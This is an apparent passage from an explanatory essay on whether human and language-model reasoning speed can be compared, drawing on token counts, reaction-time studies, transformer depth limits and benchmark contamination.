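One of their problems uses a square grid of 25 points, with identical resistors between neighbours. One corner is at zero volts, the opposite corner is at voltage *V*, and a third corner is at half of *V*. The solver must decide which of five statements about the voltages at other points are true. A physicist notices that the grid is symmetrical about the diagonal through the third corner. Swapping the two sides only exchanges the zero and the *V*, so every point on that diagonal must be at exactly half of *V*, which is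 enough to answer the question. Someone who misses the symmetry has to solve for 22 unknown voltages.

The researchers gave the problems to seven models. They report that the reasoning models used about 10,000 tokens per problem and the other models about 1,000, whereas physicists often needed only about 100. These are orders of magnitude, so the arithmetic that follows is rough. At 500 tokens a minute, the physicist's 100 tokens take 12 seconds. At 100 tokens a second, the reasoning model's 10,000 take 100 seconds:

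$$\text{speed ratio} = \frac{12\ \text{s}}{100\ \text{s}} = 0.12$$

The model that seemed 12 times faster than the physicist is now about one eighth as fast. A model without a reasoning trace would finish in 10 seconds, making it 1.2 times as fast as the physicist.

The 12 seconds are hard to believe, however, because carefully reading the grid problem's ten short formulas could take that long. The printed solution by symmetry is about 30 words long and leaves out how long a trained physicist would take to notice the symmetry and what else they might try first. The model's 10,000 tokens, by contrast, include its false starts and checks. Only timing physicists on the problem would show how long they need. If they needed two minutes, the ratio would be 1.2 for the reasoning model and 12 for the other one.

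The choice of problems also favours the physicist, because the researchers looked for cases in which one principle replaces a long calculation. If the voltages at the corners broke the symmetry, the physicist would have to solve the 22 equations too, and the model would probably win easily. Xu and colleagues also found the accuracy of all seven models unsatisfactory, so many of the 10,000-token traces ended in a wrong answer. The models included DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the much better models of late 2026 may need fewer tokens or get more answers right. The factor of 100 is therefore best read as showing that the length of a solution can reverse a comparison of speeds.

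### What a token count leaves out

Tokens are an uneven measure even between two models, because tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, follow different rules. Under the rules for numbers described in the first section, Llama 3 uses two tokens to write 232,064 and a Qwen model uses six. If both wrote 100 tokens a second, Llama would finish the number in a third of the time. Conde and colleagues point out that this makes tokens per second an unfair way to compare models with different tokenisers.

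The conversion into words has the same weakness. Steinhardt assumed four tokens for every three words because that was the main figure he found, but he suspected that three to two or even two to one was more realistic. At two to one, 100 tokens a second is 3,000 words a minute, and the model's speed falls from 12 times that of human thought to 8 times. The number of tokens per word also depends on what the model is writing, since long words with prefixes and suffixes take more tokens.

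Some models write more than others. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* defines token efficiency as the number of tokens a model uses for reasoning relative to the solution. In PhySense, the two kinds of model differed tenfold in the number of tokens they used on the same problems. Such differences are why tokens per second was a poor guide to finishing time in the first section's multiple-choice test. It was a better guide, though still an imperfect one, when Conde and colleagues asked the same models to paraphrase the questions. Tokens per second is most informative when the task fixes the amount of text, which paraphrasing largely does but reasoning does not.

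A fast stream of text can also contain very little reasoning. Steinhardt measured the models' writing speed by having them count up from 1. Counting is a sensible way to time a machine because the task hardly varies, but it requires almost no thought. The smallest model tested, with 70 million weights, wrote 31,809 tokens a minute. That is 64 times Steinhardt's rate for human thinking, yet it would be strange to conclude that the model thinks 64 times faster than a person.

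Steinhardt recognised that words per minute does not measure the same thing in humans and models. Models are often verbose, so each of their words may convey less reasoning than a human word, and he doubted that training could make them as terse as the fragments of a person's inner speech. But a model writes while it thinks, and it may produce computer code or an argument with references, which would take a person much longer to write than ordinary prose. These two effects shift the ratio of model speed to human speed in opposite directions, by amounts that depend on the task.

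Models also compute some things they don't write down, so a trace can leave out part of a model's work, just as a written solution leaves out part of the physicist's. Its length may still be a useful sign of difficulty, since the number of tokens a model writes correlates with people's response times on some problems. But this correlation doesn't mean that every token represents the same amount of reasoning. A token count treats "the" at the start of a sentence the same as "symmetry", even when recognizing the symmetry makes 22 equations unnecessary.

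## Is there an elementary step of thought that both share?

Words and tokens may be too large and uneven to serve as units, but thinking could still consist of smaller operations that each take about the same time. If so, one could count them in both a person and a model. People can't report on operations that last a twentieth of a second, so psychologists infer them by comparing response times.

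### Timing a step nobody can see

The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders introduced this method in the 1860s. In his simplest task, a person responds the same way to a signal as soon as it appears. In a harder one, several signals can appear and the person responds to only one of them, which requires telling them apart. In the hardest, each signal has its own response, so the person must also choose what to do. Suppose the average times are 200, 240 and 290 milliseconds (invented figures). Subtracting each time from the next gives 40 milliseconds for telling the signals apart and 50 for choosing a response. All three times include seeing the signal and moving the hand, so these steps cancel out.

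The other steps cancel only if adding the extra step leaves them unchanged. Someone who must choose between responses may also be less ready to move their hand, and the 50-millisecond difference would then include that delay. A single difference between two times isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, got around part of this problem by making people repeat one kind of step more often, instead of adding a new kind. Eight students each memorised a list of one to six digits. About two seconds later they saw a test digit, and pulled one lever if it was in the list and another if it was not. They pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials. The average response time rose in almost a straight line with the number of digits in the list, *s*:

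$$T(s) = 397\ \text{ms} + 38\ \text{ms} \times s$$

This gives 435 milliseconds for one digit and 625 for six. The five extra digits add 190 milliseconds, or 38 each, and any two points on the line give the same figure. Dividing each total by the number of digits would instead give 435 milliseconds per digit for the short list and 104 for the long one, because each total includes a constant 397 milliseconds. That constant covers seeing the test digit, pulling the lever and anything else that doesn't depend on the length of the list. A stiffer lever that took 100 milliseconds longer to pull would raise the constant to 497 and leave the slope at 38.

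The slope therefore measures the rate of a purely internal process, about 26 digits a second, or 38 milliseconds per digit. Sternberg points out that this is about four times as fast as people can silently name digits, so the process is not inner speech. Corbin and Marquer (2023), in *Effect of a simple experimental control*, cite a range of 35 to 45 milliseconds from Sternberg's later work.

Sternberg proposed that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one at a time. If they stopped at the first match, they would need only (*s* + 1)/2 comparisons on average when the digit was in the list, and the slope for "yes" answers would be half the slope for "no" answers. The two slopes were about equal, so Sternberg concluded that people go through the whole list even after a match. This could be faster than stopping early, because checking for a match after every comparison might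 take longer than finishing the list.

A straight line doesn't prove that the comparisons happen one after another. People could start them all at once and answer when the slowest finishes, which would also take longer for longer lists. Sternberg calculated the most delay this could cause if the comparisons were independent, and the observed delay was larger. Simultaneous comparisons that share a limited capacity are harder to rule out, because each would slow down as the list grew. In that case, 38 milliseconds would be the extra time each digit adds, not the duration of a step. Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory* reports that Sternberg reviewed fifty years of such alternatives in 2016 and still found the serial scan the best explanation.

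### Cycles of thought

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first artificial intelligence programs, proposed a more general unit. Their book *Human Problem Solving* (1972) describes thinking as made up of elementary information processes, such as comparing, copying or storing symbols. They used these processes to build a program that could solve a logic puzzle, then compared its steps with what people said while solving the same puzzle. If the program accurately described a person's thinking, the same count of elementary processes would apply to both. But the theorist decides which processes are elementary, so one theorist could write a program with 50 processes and another a program with 80, and both could fit the same person's remarks equally well.

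Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Newell later put a time on the basic step. Their Model Human Processor, a simplified picture of the mind for people who design computer interfaces, has separate processors for perception, thought and movement. DePaul University's *Model Human Processor* gives the processor for thought a cycle time of about 70 milliseconds. In each cycle, according to lecture notes from the University of Toronto (1997), the contents of working memory (the few items a person has in mind) trigger actions stored in long-term memory, which change the contents of working memory. Calvin University's *Human Abilities* says that the model isn't meant as anatomy and that there may be no single brain area for each processor.

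ACT-R, a theory of the mind that researchers run as a computer program, has a similar cycle. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, by Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, describes a version in which separate modules for perception, movement, memory and goals put pieces of information where a set of if-then rules can respond to them. Only one rule applies at a time, and each takes 50 milliseconds. Anderson, Taatgen and Byrne used this cycle to simulate people who had learned to do two tasks at once with almost no delay. Other researchers had taken such results as evidence that there is no central bottleneck. In the simulation the bottleneck remained, but after practice it caused a delay of at most one 50-millisecond cycle, which is easy to miss.

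The 50 milliseconds that ACT-R assigns to each rule is a setting in a program, and nobody has timed a single rule in a person's head. The evidence for it is how well whole simulations match people's response times, but a simulation with fewer, slower rules could match many of the same times.

It is also unclear at which scale to count. DePaul University's *Psychological Fundamentals for HCI* gives Newell's division of human activity into bands of time:

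| Band | What happens in it | Typical duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological | Neurons and circuits | under 10 ms |
| Cognitive | Mental operations | 100 ms to 10 s |
| Rational | Tasks | minutes to hours |
| Social | Joint activity | days to months |

A cycle of 50 or 70 milliseconds falls between the biological band and the cognitive one. The person who took 60 seconds to multiply 592 by 392 carried out 23 arithmetic operations, but had time for 1,200 ACT-R cycles of 50 milliseconds, or about 860 cycles of 70 milliseconds. That is roughly 40 to 50 cycles per operation, including those spent reading and writing digits, so the number of steps in the calculation depends on the band used to count them.

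### A hundred steps in half a second

Neurons set a limit on how many steps can follow one another. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made this argument in 1982, and Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, repeat it. People need about half a second to name a picture or to decide whether a sound is an English noun. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs. At 5 milliseconds each,

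$$\frac{500\ \text{ms}}{5\ \text{ms per step}} = 100\ \text{steps}$$

The best programs for such tasks in 1987 took millions of steps and were less general. Feldman and colleagues concluded that any theory of how the brain does these tasks must use only about a hundred sequential steps. In *Cortical connections and parallel processing*, first published in 1986, Ballard (2010) starts from the same factor of a hundred and infers that the cortex computes massively in parallel.

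The argument is convincing because it needs so few assumptions. Even if neurons took 2 milliseconds per step, there would be time for only 250 steps. The limit is also generous, since signals take up part of the half-second travelling from the eye and to the mouth. But it restricts only the number of steps in sequence, not how much happens at each step, when billions of neurons may be active. It also applies only to quick responses. Someone who thinks for a minute has time for 12,000 5-millisecond steps, and we can't tell from the argument how many of them are needed.

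### A layer, a pass or a written inference

Language models also do a great deal of work in parallel and few steps in series. Three obvious candidates for a machine's elementary step are a layer, a forward pass and a written inference. In Erdil's assumed model from the second section, which has 100 layers and takes 20 milliseconds per token, a layer takes 0.2 milliseconds and a forward pass takes 20. A written inference, such as "9 × 2 = 18, write 8, carry 1", might take 15 tokens, or 300 milliseconds.

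If each human step counts as equivalent to each machine step in turn, the machine's speed relative to the person's is:

| Human step | One layer (0.2 ms) | One forward pass (20 ms) | One written inference (300 ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response of a neuron (5 ms) | 25 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Comparison in Sternberg's task (38 ms) | 190 | 1.9 | 0.13 |
| ACT-R cycle (50 ms) | 250 | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| Model Human Processor cycle (70 ms) | 350 | 3.5 | 0.23 |

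The machine is anywhere from 350 times faster to 60 times slower, depending on which human and machine steps are paired. Most of these pairs are arbitrary. The most natural match is between a forward pass and a cognitive cycle, because both take in the current state of a problem and make one small change to it. A cycle changes working memory, while a pass adds a token to the text. At 50 tokens a second, this match would make the model two to four times as fast as a person, and better hardware would make it faster. But some passes only add a word like "the", and nobody has shown that a pass does as much as a cycle.

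### Why writing adds steps

Computer scientists know more about what a single pass can't do. The models discussed here are transformers, networks in which each layer processes all the input tokens in parallel. The number of layers therefore sets the longest chain of dependent steps in a pass, which stays the same whether the question has ten tokens or ten thousand.

Suppose someone reads out a list of shuffles of five cups and asks for the final order. A person following along updates the order once per shuffle. If the list has 1,000 shuffles, a network with 100 layers can't make 1,000 updates in a row in one pass. But two successive shuffles are equivalent to one combined shuffle, so the network could combine all neighbouring pairs at the same time, then pairs of pairs, and reach the answer after 10 rounds. A million shuffles would need only 20. The number of rounds still grows with the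 list while the number of layers stays fixed, so any given network will fail on a long enough list.

This is an example of a general limit. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarises earlier proofs that a transformer which answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, those that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve without becoming impractically wide. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), most experts believe that rearranging five objects lies outside this class, though nobody has proved it.

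A model can get past this limit by writing out its steps, because each new token is fed back into the first layer and the next pass can build on the result of the last one. A model that writes down the order of the cups after every shuffle has to make only one update at a time. A model with 100 layers that writes 200 tokens can carry out a chain of computation up to 20,000 layers long.

Merrill and Sabharwal work out how much a transformer gains from different amounts of writing. If the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight at best. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The cups are an example, with their 120 possible orders as the states. If the number of tokens can grow as any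 fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is also a fixed power of the length.

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof limits how many steps of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, one token can be worth, but the range is too wide for the token to serve as a unit. A transformer can imitate *t* steps by writing *t* tokens, so a token is worth at least one step. In the other direction, they show only that a Turing machine can reproduce what a transformer does with *t* tokens in about *t*² steps, when the trace is longer than the question. The upper limit on a token's value therefore grows with the length of the trace.

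The results also concern what some transformer with ideal weights could do, using a simplified form of attention (the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones) and a slightly altered architecture. They don't show that training produces such a model. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* also mentions experiments in which models improved after seeing examples with incorrect reasoning steps. The form of the steps may matter as much as their content, so one can't assume that every written inference contributes to the answer in the way it seems to.

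A machine can even go through many rounds without gaining depth. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) examines diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine the whole output over many rounds. It proves that if a network limited to TC⁰ carries out each round, the complete system is still limited to TC⁰, however many rounds it runs. Counting rounds would greatly overstate how much serial work such a system can do.

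### Imagined routes through a maze

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) used the same kind of step to describe people and a network doing the same task. The researchers asked 94 people to steer through mazes of 16 squares. Participants first had to find a hidden reward. The program then moved them to random squares, and they had to get back to the reward as often as possible within 20 seconds.

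The researchers also timed participants in mazes that displayed the best route, to separate thinking from seeing and pressing keys. They used these times to estimate how much of each response time was spent planning, a statistical version of Donders' subtraction.

The researchers trained a small network on the same task. At each point it could either make a move, which took 400 milliseconds of the 20 seconds, or run a rollout, a simulated sequence of up to eight moves, which took 120. The network learned when to do each during training. Afterward, it ran a rollout at about 30% of these points, mostly far from the goal and early in a trial, which is also when people thought longest. When the researchers forced it to run more rollouts before setting off, it found shorter routes, and the benefit continued up to at least 15 rollouts.

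A rollout meets several of the requirements for a unit. Researchers can count rollouts exactly in the network, each one does recognisable work, and running more of them improves the result. Animals show signs of something similar. Jensen and colleagues reanalysed recordings from rats in a maze, whose brains replayed possible routes while they stood still. When a replayed route reached the goal, the rat's next move was more likely to follow it.

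However, the network's probability of running a rollout correlated only weakly with human thinking time, at 0.186. Distance to the goal correlated more strongly, at 0.272, and after the researchers controlled for distance, the correlation with rollouts fell to 0.070. That is more than chance would produce, but it leaves nearly all the variation in people's thinking times unexplained.

The 120 milliseconds is also an assumption based on earlier research, not a measurement of these participants. With that value, the network's average thinking time was about 50 milliseconds shorter than people's, and Jensen and colleagues give the assumed duration as one possible reason. The comparison doesn't use the time the computer actually took to run a rollout. The network thinks at roughly human speed because its designers assigned each rollout a human-like duration, so the study describes planning in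 the same terms for both but doesn't provide a speed ratio.

### Different methods share no step

Jensen and colleagues could count rollouts on both sides because they built a network that plans the way they suspect people do. Nothing guarantees that a language model does. In Sternberg's task, a transformer can compare the test digit with every digit in the list within a single layer, so a list of six takes no more serial steps than a list of one. Each extra digit adds 38 milliseconds to a person's response time and would add close to zero to the model's. For a list of four digits, a person needs about 550 milliseconds and a model that answers in one pass needs 20, so the person takes about 27 times as long. The ratio per comparison would be 38 divided by a number close to zero, because a model doesn't have to make these comparisons, the best-measured step in human thinking, one after another.

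The same happens with 592 × 392, because the school method, the shortcut through 400 and whatever the Llama models did involve different steps. A count of steps describes a method, so two solvers using different methods have no common step to count. This objection applies to elementary information processes, cognitive cycles and written inferences, and better measurement wouldn't remove it.

### Counting the steps a problem demands

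The best reply is to count the steps that the problem requires of any solver, rather than the steps that a particular solver takes. Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but each number in a hard puzzle depends on others that the solver has to find first. Many easy puzzles may take as much work in total as one hard puzzle, but extra helpers speed up only the easy ones.

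A problem is inherently serial if no network of reasonable width can solve it in a number of layers that grows much more slowly than the input. One example is Rule 110, in which a row of black and white cells produces a new row at each step. Each cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, so there are only eight cases to remember. Mathematicians have proved that this system can carry out any computation. To find the colour of a cell in row 1,000, one generally has to work through the rows before it. A person and a machine would both have to do this, whatever their methods, so rows per second looks like a fair measure.

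The claim that such problems have no fast parallel solution rests on a conjecture that nearly all experts accept but nobody has proved. Liu and colleagues add that the claim applies to the worst case. Most instances that come up in practice may have shortcuts, and a good enough approximate answer may need far fewer steps.

Even if the conjecture holds, it doesn't fix the number of steps. A colour two rows down depends on five cells, so somebody who remembered 32 cases instead of eight could skip every other row. With about two million cases, they could move ten rows at a time. Liu and colleagues describe the general tradeoff: a network can be made shallower if it is also made exponentially wider. Theory can therefore show that the chain must grow with the problem, but not that row 1,000 takes 1,000 steps.

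For other problems, the required chain is too short to be much use as a measure. The school method of long multiplication carries digits from right to left, but multiplication doesn't require working in that order. A suitable circuit can multiply two numbers of any length in a fixed number of layers. By this standard, 592 × 392 needs only a few dependent steps, although a person may spend a minute on it. The required steps are a minimum, and real solvers may take far more.

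The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, a different way to measure the work in a problem independently of who or what solves it. It starts from the shortest computer program that produces a given result. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself*, treats this program as the most plausible explanation of how the result arose, and its running time as the amount of work involved. Because a slightly longer program might run much faster, the full definition has two parameters. A result is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in less than time *d* could be compressed by at least *s* bits. Antunes, Souto and Vitanyi (2017) describe depth more simply as the least time a nearly incompressible program needs to compute the result.

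A short program can calculate the first million digits of pi, but it needs some time. A program that contains the digits can print them sooner, but it is over three million bits long, and nearly all of those bits are unnecessary because a short program could produce the same output. Logical depth therefore measures the work of calculating the digits rather than the work of printing stored ones, regardless of who or what presents them.

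Bennett also defines the depth of one result relative to another, which fits the relation between a question and its answer. Relative depth is close to what a unit of reasoning should measure, because it would credit a person and a machine with the same amount of work for answering the same question.

But nobody can calculate a result's depth in practice. Proving that a result is deep would require finding every program that produces it quickly and showing that each could be shorter. There are more than 10<sup>30</sup> programs of up to 100 bits, which is very short for a program. To prove that a result is shallow, one would have to take a fast program that produces it and show that no much shorter program does the same. No general method can do that, because it would have to determine which of the shorter programs ever stop, which is Alan Turing's halting problem.

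The definition also fails for small problems. A program that prints 232,064 is about as short as one that calculates it by multiplying, so the answer has almost no depth. Bennett also usually measures time in machine cycles, which count all the work and not just the steps that must happen in sequence, although he allows for measures that account for parallel work.

Sternberg's method can rescue part of the idea without an exact count. One could give people and a model Rule 110 problems with 5, 10 and 20 rows and plot their times against the number of rows. If each extra row took a person 10 seconds and the model 0.4, the ratio of the slopes would be 25, without the time for reading the question and entering the answer. The shape of the line would also give a hint about the method. Somebody who works row by row should produce a straight line, while somebody who finds a way to combine rows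 in pairs should produce a curve that flattens out. (Sternberg made a similar check, and a curve of that type fitted the students' times significantly worse than a straight line.)

The ratio would hold for rows of Rule 110, but another kind of chain could give a different one. It would also be meaningful only if both the person and the model worked through the rows, and a model trained on the same patterns might not need to.

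## How do memorised answers make a thinker look fast?

A person who remembers an answer can give it without working it out, so a short response time may reflect retrieval of a stored answer rather than fast thinking. Retrieval also affects the slopes in the previous section, because a slope measures the speed of a step only if people carry out that step every time, and in simple addition they may not.

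In 1972, the psychologists Guy Groen and John Parkman gave first graders sums no larger than 5 + 4 and timed how long they took to press a button with the answer. *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (Barrouillet and Thevenot, 2013) reports that the smaller of the two numbers best predicted the children's times, with each extra unit adding 410 milliseconds. This is consistent with the children starting at the larger number and counting up, so that 2 + 4 becomes "4, 5, 6". In adults, each extra unit added only 20 milliseconds.

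If both slopes showed how fast people count, adults would count 50 numbers a second, about 20 times as fast as six-year-olds. Groen and Parkman thought this implausible. For comparison, Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021), in *Automatization through Practice*, cite a rate of 125 milliseconds per letter when people recite, aloud or silently. Groen and Parkman proposed that adults remember the answer on about 95% of trials, which takes the same time for every sum, and count as slowly as children on the other 5%:

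$$0.05 \times 400\ \text{ms} = 20\ \text{ms}$$

On this reading, adults count no faster than six-year-olds but do it much less often. The 20 milliseconds per step is therefore an average over many trials with no counting and a few with slow counting, not the time anyone takes for a single step.

Dewi and colleagues also give slopes for the ages in between, 260 milliseconds for third graders and 120 for sixth graders. If everyone counts at 400 milliseconds a step, third graders count on 65% of sums and sixth graders on 30%. But the slopes would also shrink if children got faster at counting, and a single slope can't separate the two explanations:

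$$\text{slope} = (1 - p) \times \text{time per count}$$

Here *p* is the share of trials in which the person retrieves the answer. If adults count at the speed of recitation, 125 milliseconds a step, they must count in 16% of trials to produce the same 20-millisecond slope.

### Do adults really remember small sums?

Later researchers disputed the 95% figure. In 1996, LeFevre and colleagues asked 16 adults how they had solved each sum. Barrouillet and Thevenot report that these adults remembered the answer more than 80% of the time for small sums but only 47% of the time for large ones, excluding pairs of equal numbers such as 8 + 8.

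Others doubted that retrieval takes the same time for every sum. *Storage and retrieval of addition facts* (Butterworth, Zorzi and colleagues, 2001) gives an equation from a 1978 study by Ashcraft and Battaglia, in which the response time is 906 milliseconds plus 1.15 times the square of the sum. By this equation, 2 + 3 takes 935 milliseconds and 4 + 5 takes 999. Counting should produce a straight line instead of a curve, so Ashcraft suggested that people search a mental table of sums and take longer to reach the large ones. People may instead be slower on large sums because they practise them less, or because similar sums interfere with one another in memory. If any of these explanations is right, the 20 milliseconds need not include any counting. But the curve came from only 12 people, and the sum and its square correlated so closely (0.966) that a curve could hardly be distinguished from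 a line.

Barrouillet and Thevenot think that adults may add small numbers by counting very fast. They analysed how long 91 students took to add pairs of numbers from 1 to 4, with each pair repeated six times. The times rose steadily with both numbers, from 676 milliseconds for 1 + 2 to 752 for 3 + 4. They suggest that people move along a mental number line so quickly that it feels like remembering.

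Chen and Campbell (2017), in *“Compacted” procedures for adults’ simple addition*, defend the view that adults remember the answers. They point to a similar experiment, in which 51 adults who nearly always reported remembering took 795 milliseconds to add 1 and 4 but 843 to add 2 and 3, although counting through both numbers takes five steps in either case. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?*, reply that Chen and Campbell's own theory of interference predicts longer times for larger sums in general. In the experiment, times did not rise for sums from 7 to 10 that included a number above 4. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, a brain-imaging study, found the same difference between very small and slightly larger sums, so the pattern seems real, though its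 cause remains open. Depending on who is right, adults adding very small numbers either count at up to 20 times the speed of six-year-olds or don't count at all.

### Logan's race

*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) explains how practice could lead people from computing answers to remembering them. The theory assumes that people store a separate memory, or instance, each time they solve a problem. When the same problem comes up again, they start retrieving all these instances and computing the answer at the same time, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer.

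Having more instances makes retrieval faster even if each instance is as slow as before. Suppose that retrieving one instance takes between 400 and 800 milliseconds, with every time in that range equally likely. With one instance, the average is 600 milliseconds. With three, the fastest takes 500 on average, and with seven it takes 450. The first few repetitions therefore help most. Logan shows that response times should roughly follow a power function:

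$$\text{response time} = a + b\,N^{-c}$$

*N* is the number of times the person has practised the problem, *a* is the time that practice cannot remove, *b* is the time that practice can save, and *c* sets how quickly practice saves that time.

The computation itself never gets faster in this theory. In Logan's simulations, it finished before memory retrieval only 21% of the time after 16 encounters with a problem and 16% after 32. Practice also hid differences in computing speed. When Logan compared a computation that took 350 milliseconds on average with one that took 450, the response times differed by 97 milliseconds on the first encounter but by only 15 on the 32nd. Someone who timed only practised people would conclude that they all compute at nearly the same speed.

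Logan and Klapp tested the theory with alphabet arithmetic, in which A + 2 = C because C comes two letters after A. Participants judged whether such equations were true, at first by counting through the alphabet. They practised with ten letters and the numbers 2 to 5, for 480 trials in each of 12 sessions. Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues (2020) report in *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks Favors Counting over Retrieval* that each extra letter added 486 milliseconds to response times in the first session and only 45 in the last.

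In a 13th session, the participants saw equations from the other half of the alphabet, and the slope rose back to about 400 milliseconds. This is strong evidence that they had learned particular answers, because if practice had made them faster at counting through letters in general, they should have been faster with the new letters too.

But Thevenot and colleagues doubt that the participants stopped counting. Several people had deliberately memorised the equations with 5, which were the hardest, and then answered them faster than the equations with 4. Logan, who tried the task himself, remembered A + 5 = F by thinking of the psychologist A. F. Sanders. These memorised answers flattened the average slope. Without the equations with 5, the slope was still about 125 milliseconds per letter, the same as the speed of recitation. Thevenot and colleagues had 19 students practise for 25 sessions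 and found that answers still took longer as the number added grew, even when they left out the largest number. They conclude that practice speeds up counting. If they are right, the slope's return to 400 milliseconds in Logan and Klapp's experiment means that people had become faster only at counting through the letters they had practised.

Rickard (1997) used other kinds of invented arithmetic and found that people had switched completely to memory by about the 60th encounter with a problem. A power function fitted the times for computed answers and remembered answers separately, but not all the times together. Rickard concluded that the results did not support Logan's theory. Under both Rickard's theory and Logan's, however, practice changes how people reach an answer, so an average over all their answer times is misleading.

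### What an average hides

When somebody retrieves some answers and computes the others, their average time is a mixture:

$$\text{mean time} = p \times \text{retrieval time} + (1 - p) \times \text{computation time}$$

Suppose a person remembers 90% of the answers, taking half a second each, and needs 10 seconds to compute each of the others. The mean is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45 seconds. Compared with somebody who computes every answer in 10 seconds, this person looks almost seven times as fast, although they compute at exactly the same speed. (If memory and computation race, as in Logan's theory, the two times in the formula are averages over the trials on which each one finishes first.)

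The last column of the table shows how much faster the person would look if they really computed twice as fast, taking 5 seconds instead of 10.

| Share of answers retrieved | Mean time | Apparent gain from memory | Apparent gain from computing twice as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 s | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5.25 s | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.45 s | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 s | 17 | 1.1 |

When somebody retrieves 99% of the answers, doubling their computing speed makes them look only about 9% faster. Using the median (the middle value when the times are in order) makes the problem worse. If the person retrieves more than half of the answers, the median in this example is half a second, however long the computation takes.

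With people, researchers can look at individual response times, so they can tell nine answers at half a second each and one at 10 seconds from ten answers at 1.45 seconds each. They can also ask people how they solved each problem. This helps because learners usually use several methods, as *Connecting process models to response times through Bayesian hierarchical regression analysis* explains for children's addition. Geary and Wiley (1991), in *Cognitive Addition*, recorded the method used on every trial by 60 young and 60 elderly adults. The young adults solved the sums faster overall, but on trials where people remembered the answer, the study found no reliable difference between the groups in the rate of retrieval.

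This approach doesn't work for a language model that answers without writing a trace first, because a forward pass takes the same time whether the network retrieves the answer or computes it. Memory instead affects how likely a short answer is to be correct. If a model has stored 232,064 as the product of 592 and 392, it can write the correct answer in a fifth of a second, which gives the speed ratio of 300 from the first section. A model without the stored answer may need a trace of 200 tokens to get it right.

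### Test questions in the training data

Models learn from enormous amounts of text, which often include published test questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes test-data contamination, in which the model has trained on the test questions or near copies, from task contamination, in which it has trained on many other questions of the same type. The guide gives the example of GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level word problems. A model that has seen three such questions may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may be able to answer the next by completing a familiar pattern.

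Suppose a test question asks how many loaves a baker sells in a day if he sells 14 in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. The answer is 42. One way to check for contamination is to write a new question that needs the same two steps. Researchers did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of new questions written to match those in GSM8K. Another way is to keep the question and change its details, as GSM-Symbolic did the same year. If the baker becomes a farmer who sells 17 eggs in the morning, the answer is 51, and a model that still answers 42 is probably repeating a stored answer. Researchers can also use questions that people wrote after the model's training ended. The models first tested with GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic are long out of date, but the methods are still useful.

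Memorisation remains a problem for small models on old tests. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives four small open models a contamination score for MATH, a collection of competition problems. The scores range from 26.3% for Google's Gemma-2-2B to 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, compared with 14.8% for the reference model, Pythia-1.4B. The researchers also made a version of GSM8K that keeps the wording but redefines the arithmetic operators, so that remembering the original answer doesn't help. All the models scored zero for contamination on this version. The researchers suspect that memorised answers also hid part of the benefit of their reasoning method, which improved results on MATH and GSM8K only modestly. The last column of the table shows the same effect, since better computation makes little difference to answers a model already knows.

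Memorisation seemed to make little difference on a harder test, *QEDBENCH* (2026), which asks models for university-level proofs. The researchers had an AI system search the internet for solutions to its 272 problems and obtained reliable results for 214, of which 88 had a solution online and 126 did not. The pass rate across five models was only about one percentage point higher when a solution was online, which could easily be chance. The researchers attribute this to their grading, which penalises answers that join memorised fragments without a complete argument. However, a model could still have seen a solution that the search didn't find, for example in a book. Problems with online solutions may also differ in difficulty from the others, which could hide an effect.

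*EternalMath* (2026) takes its problems from new research papers. Models did only negligibly worse on problems from papers published after their training ended. Its researchers accept that some task contamination is unavoidable, because models are trained on so much general mathematics. Still, the two studies make it unlikely that most of the models' success on such problems comes from training on the exact questions.

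### Accuracy does not give the share retrieved

None of these tests measures *p*, the share of answers that a model retrieves. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 original questions correctly and 80 of 100 altered ones, and the altered questions are no harder. It must have relied on stored material for at least 10 of the original questions. But it may have retrieved the other 80 answers too, even though it could have worked them out, so *p* could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. With the times in the mixture example, memory would make the model look 1.1 to 6.9 times as fast.

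Even if accuracy doesn't fall, the model may have retrieved many answers. On QEDBENCH, a model that remembered a proof it could have worked out itself would get the same score and might finish much sooner. The result is good evidence that the models didn't need stored solutions to get their scores, but it doesn't show how much time stored solutions saved them.

In the alphabet arithmetic experiments, measuring only accuracy would miss almost everything that practice changed. Accuracy rose only from 96% to 99% over the 25 sessions in Thevenot and colleagues' study. In Logan's account of the original experiment, average response times ranged from 4.3 seconds down to 0.8.

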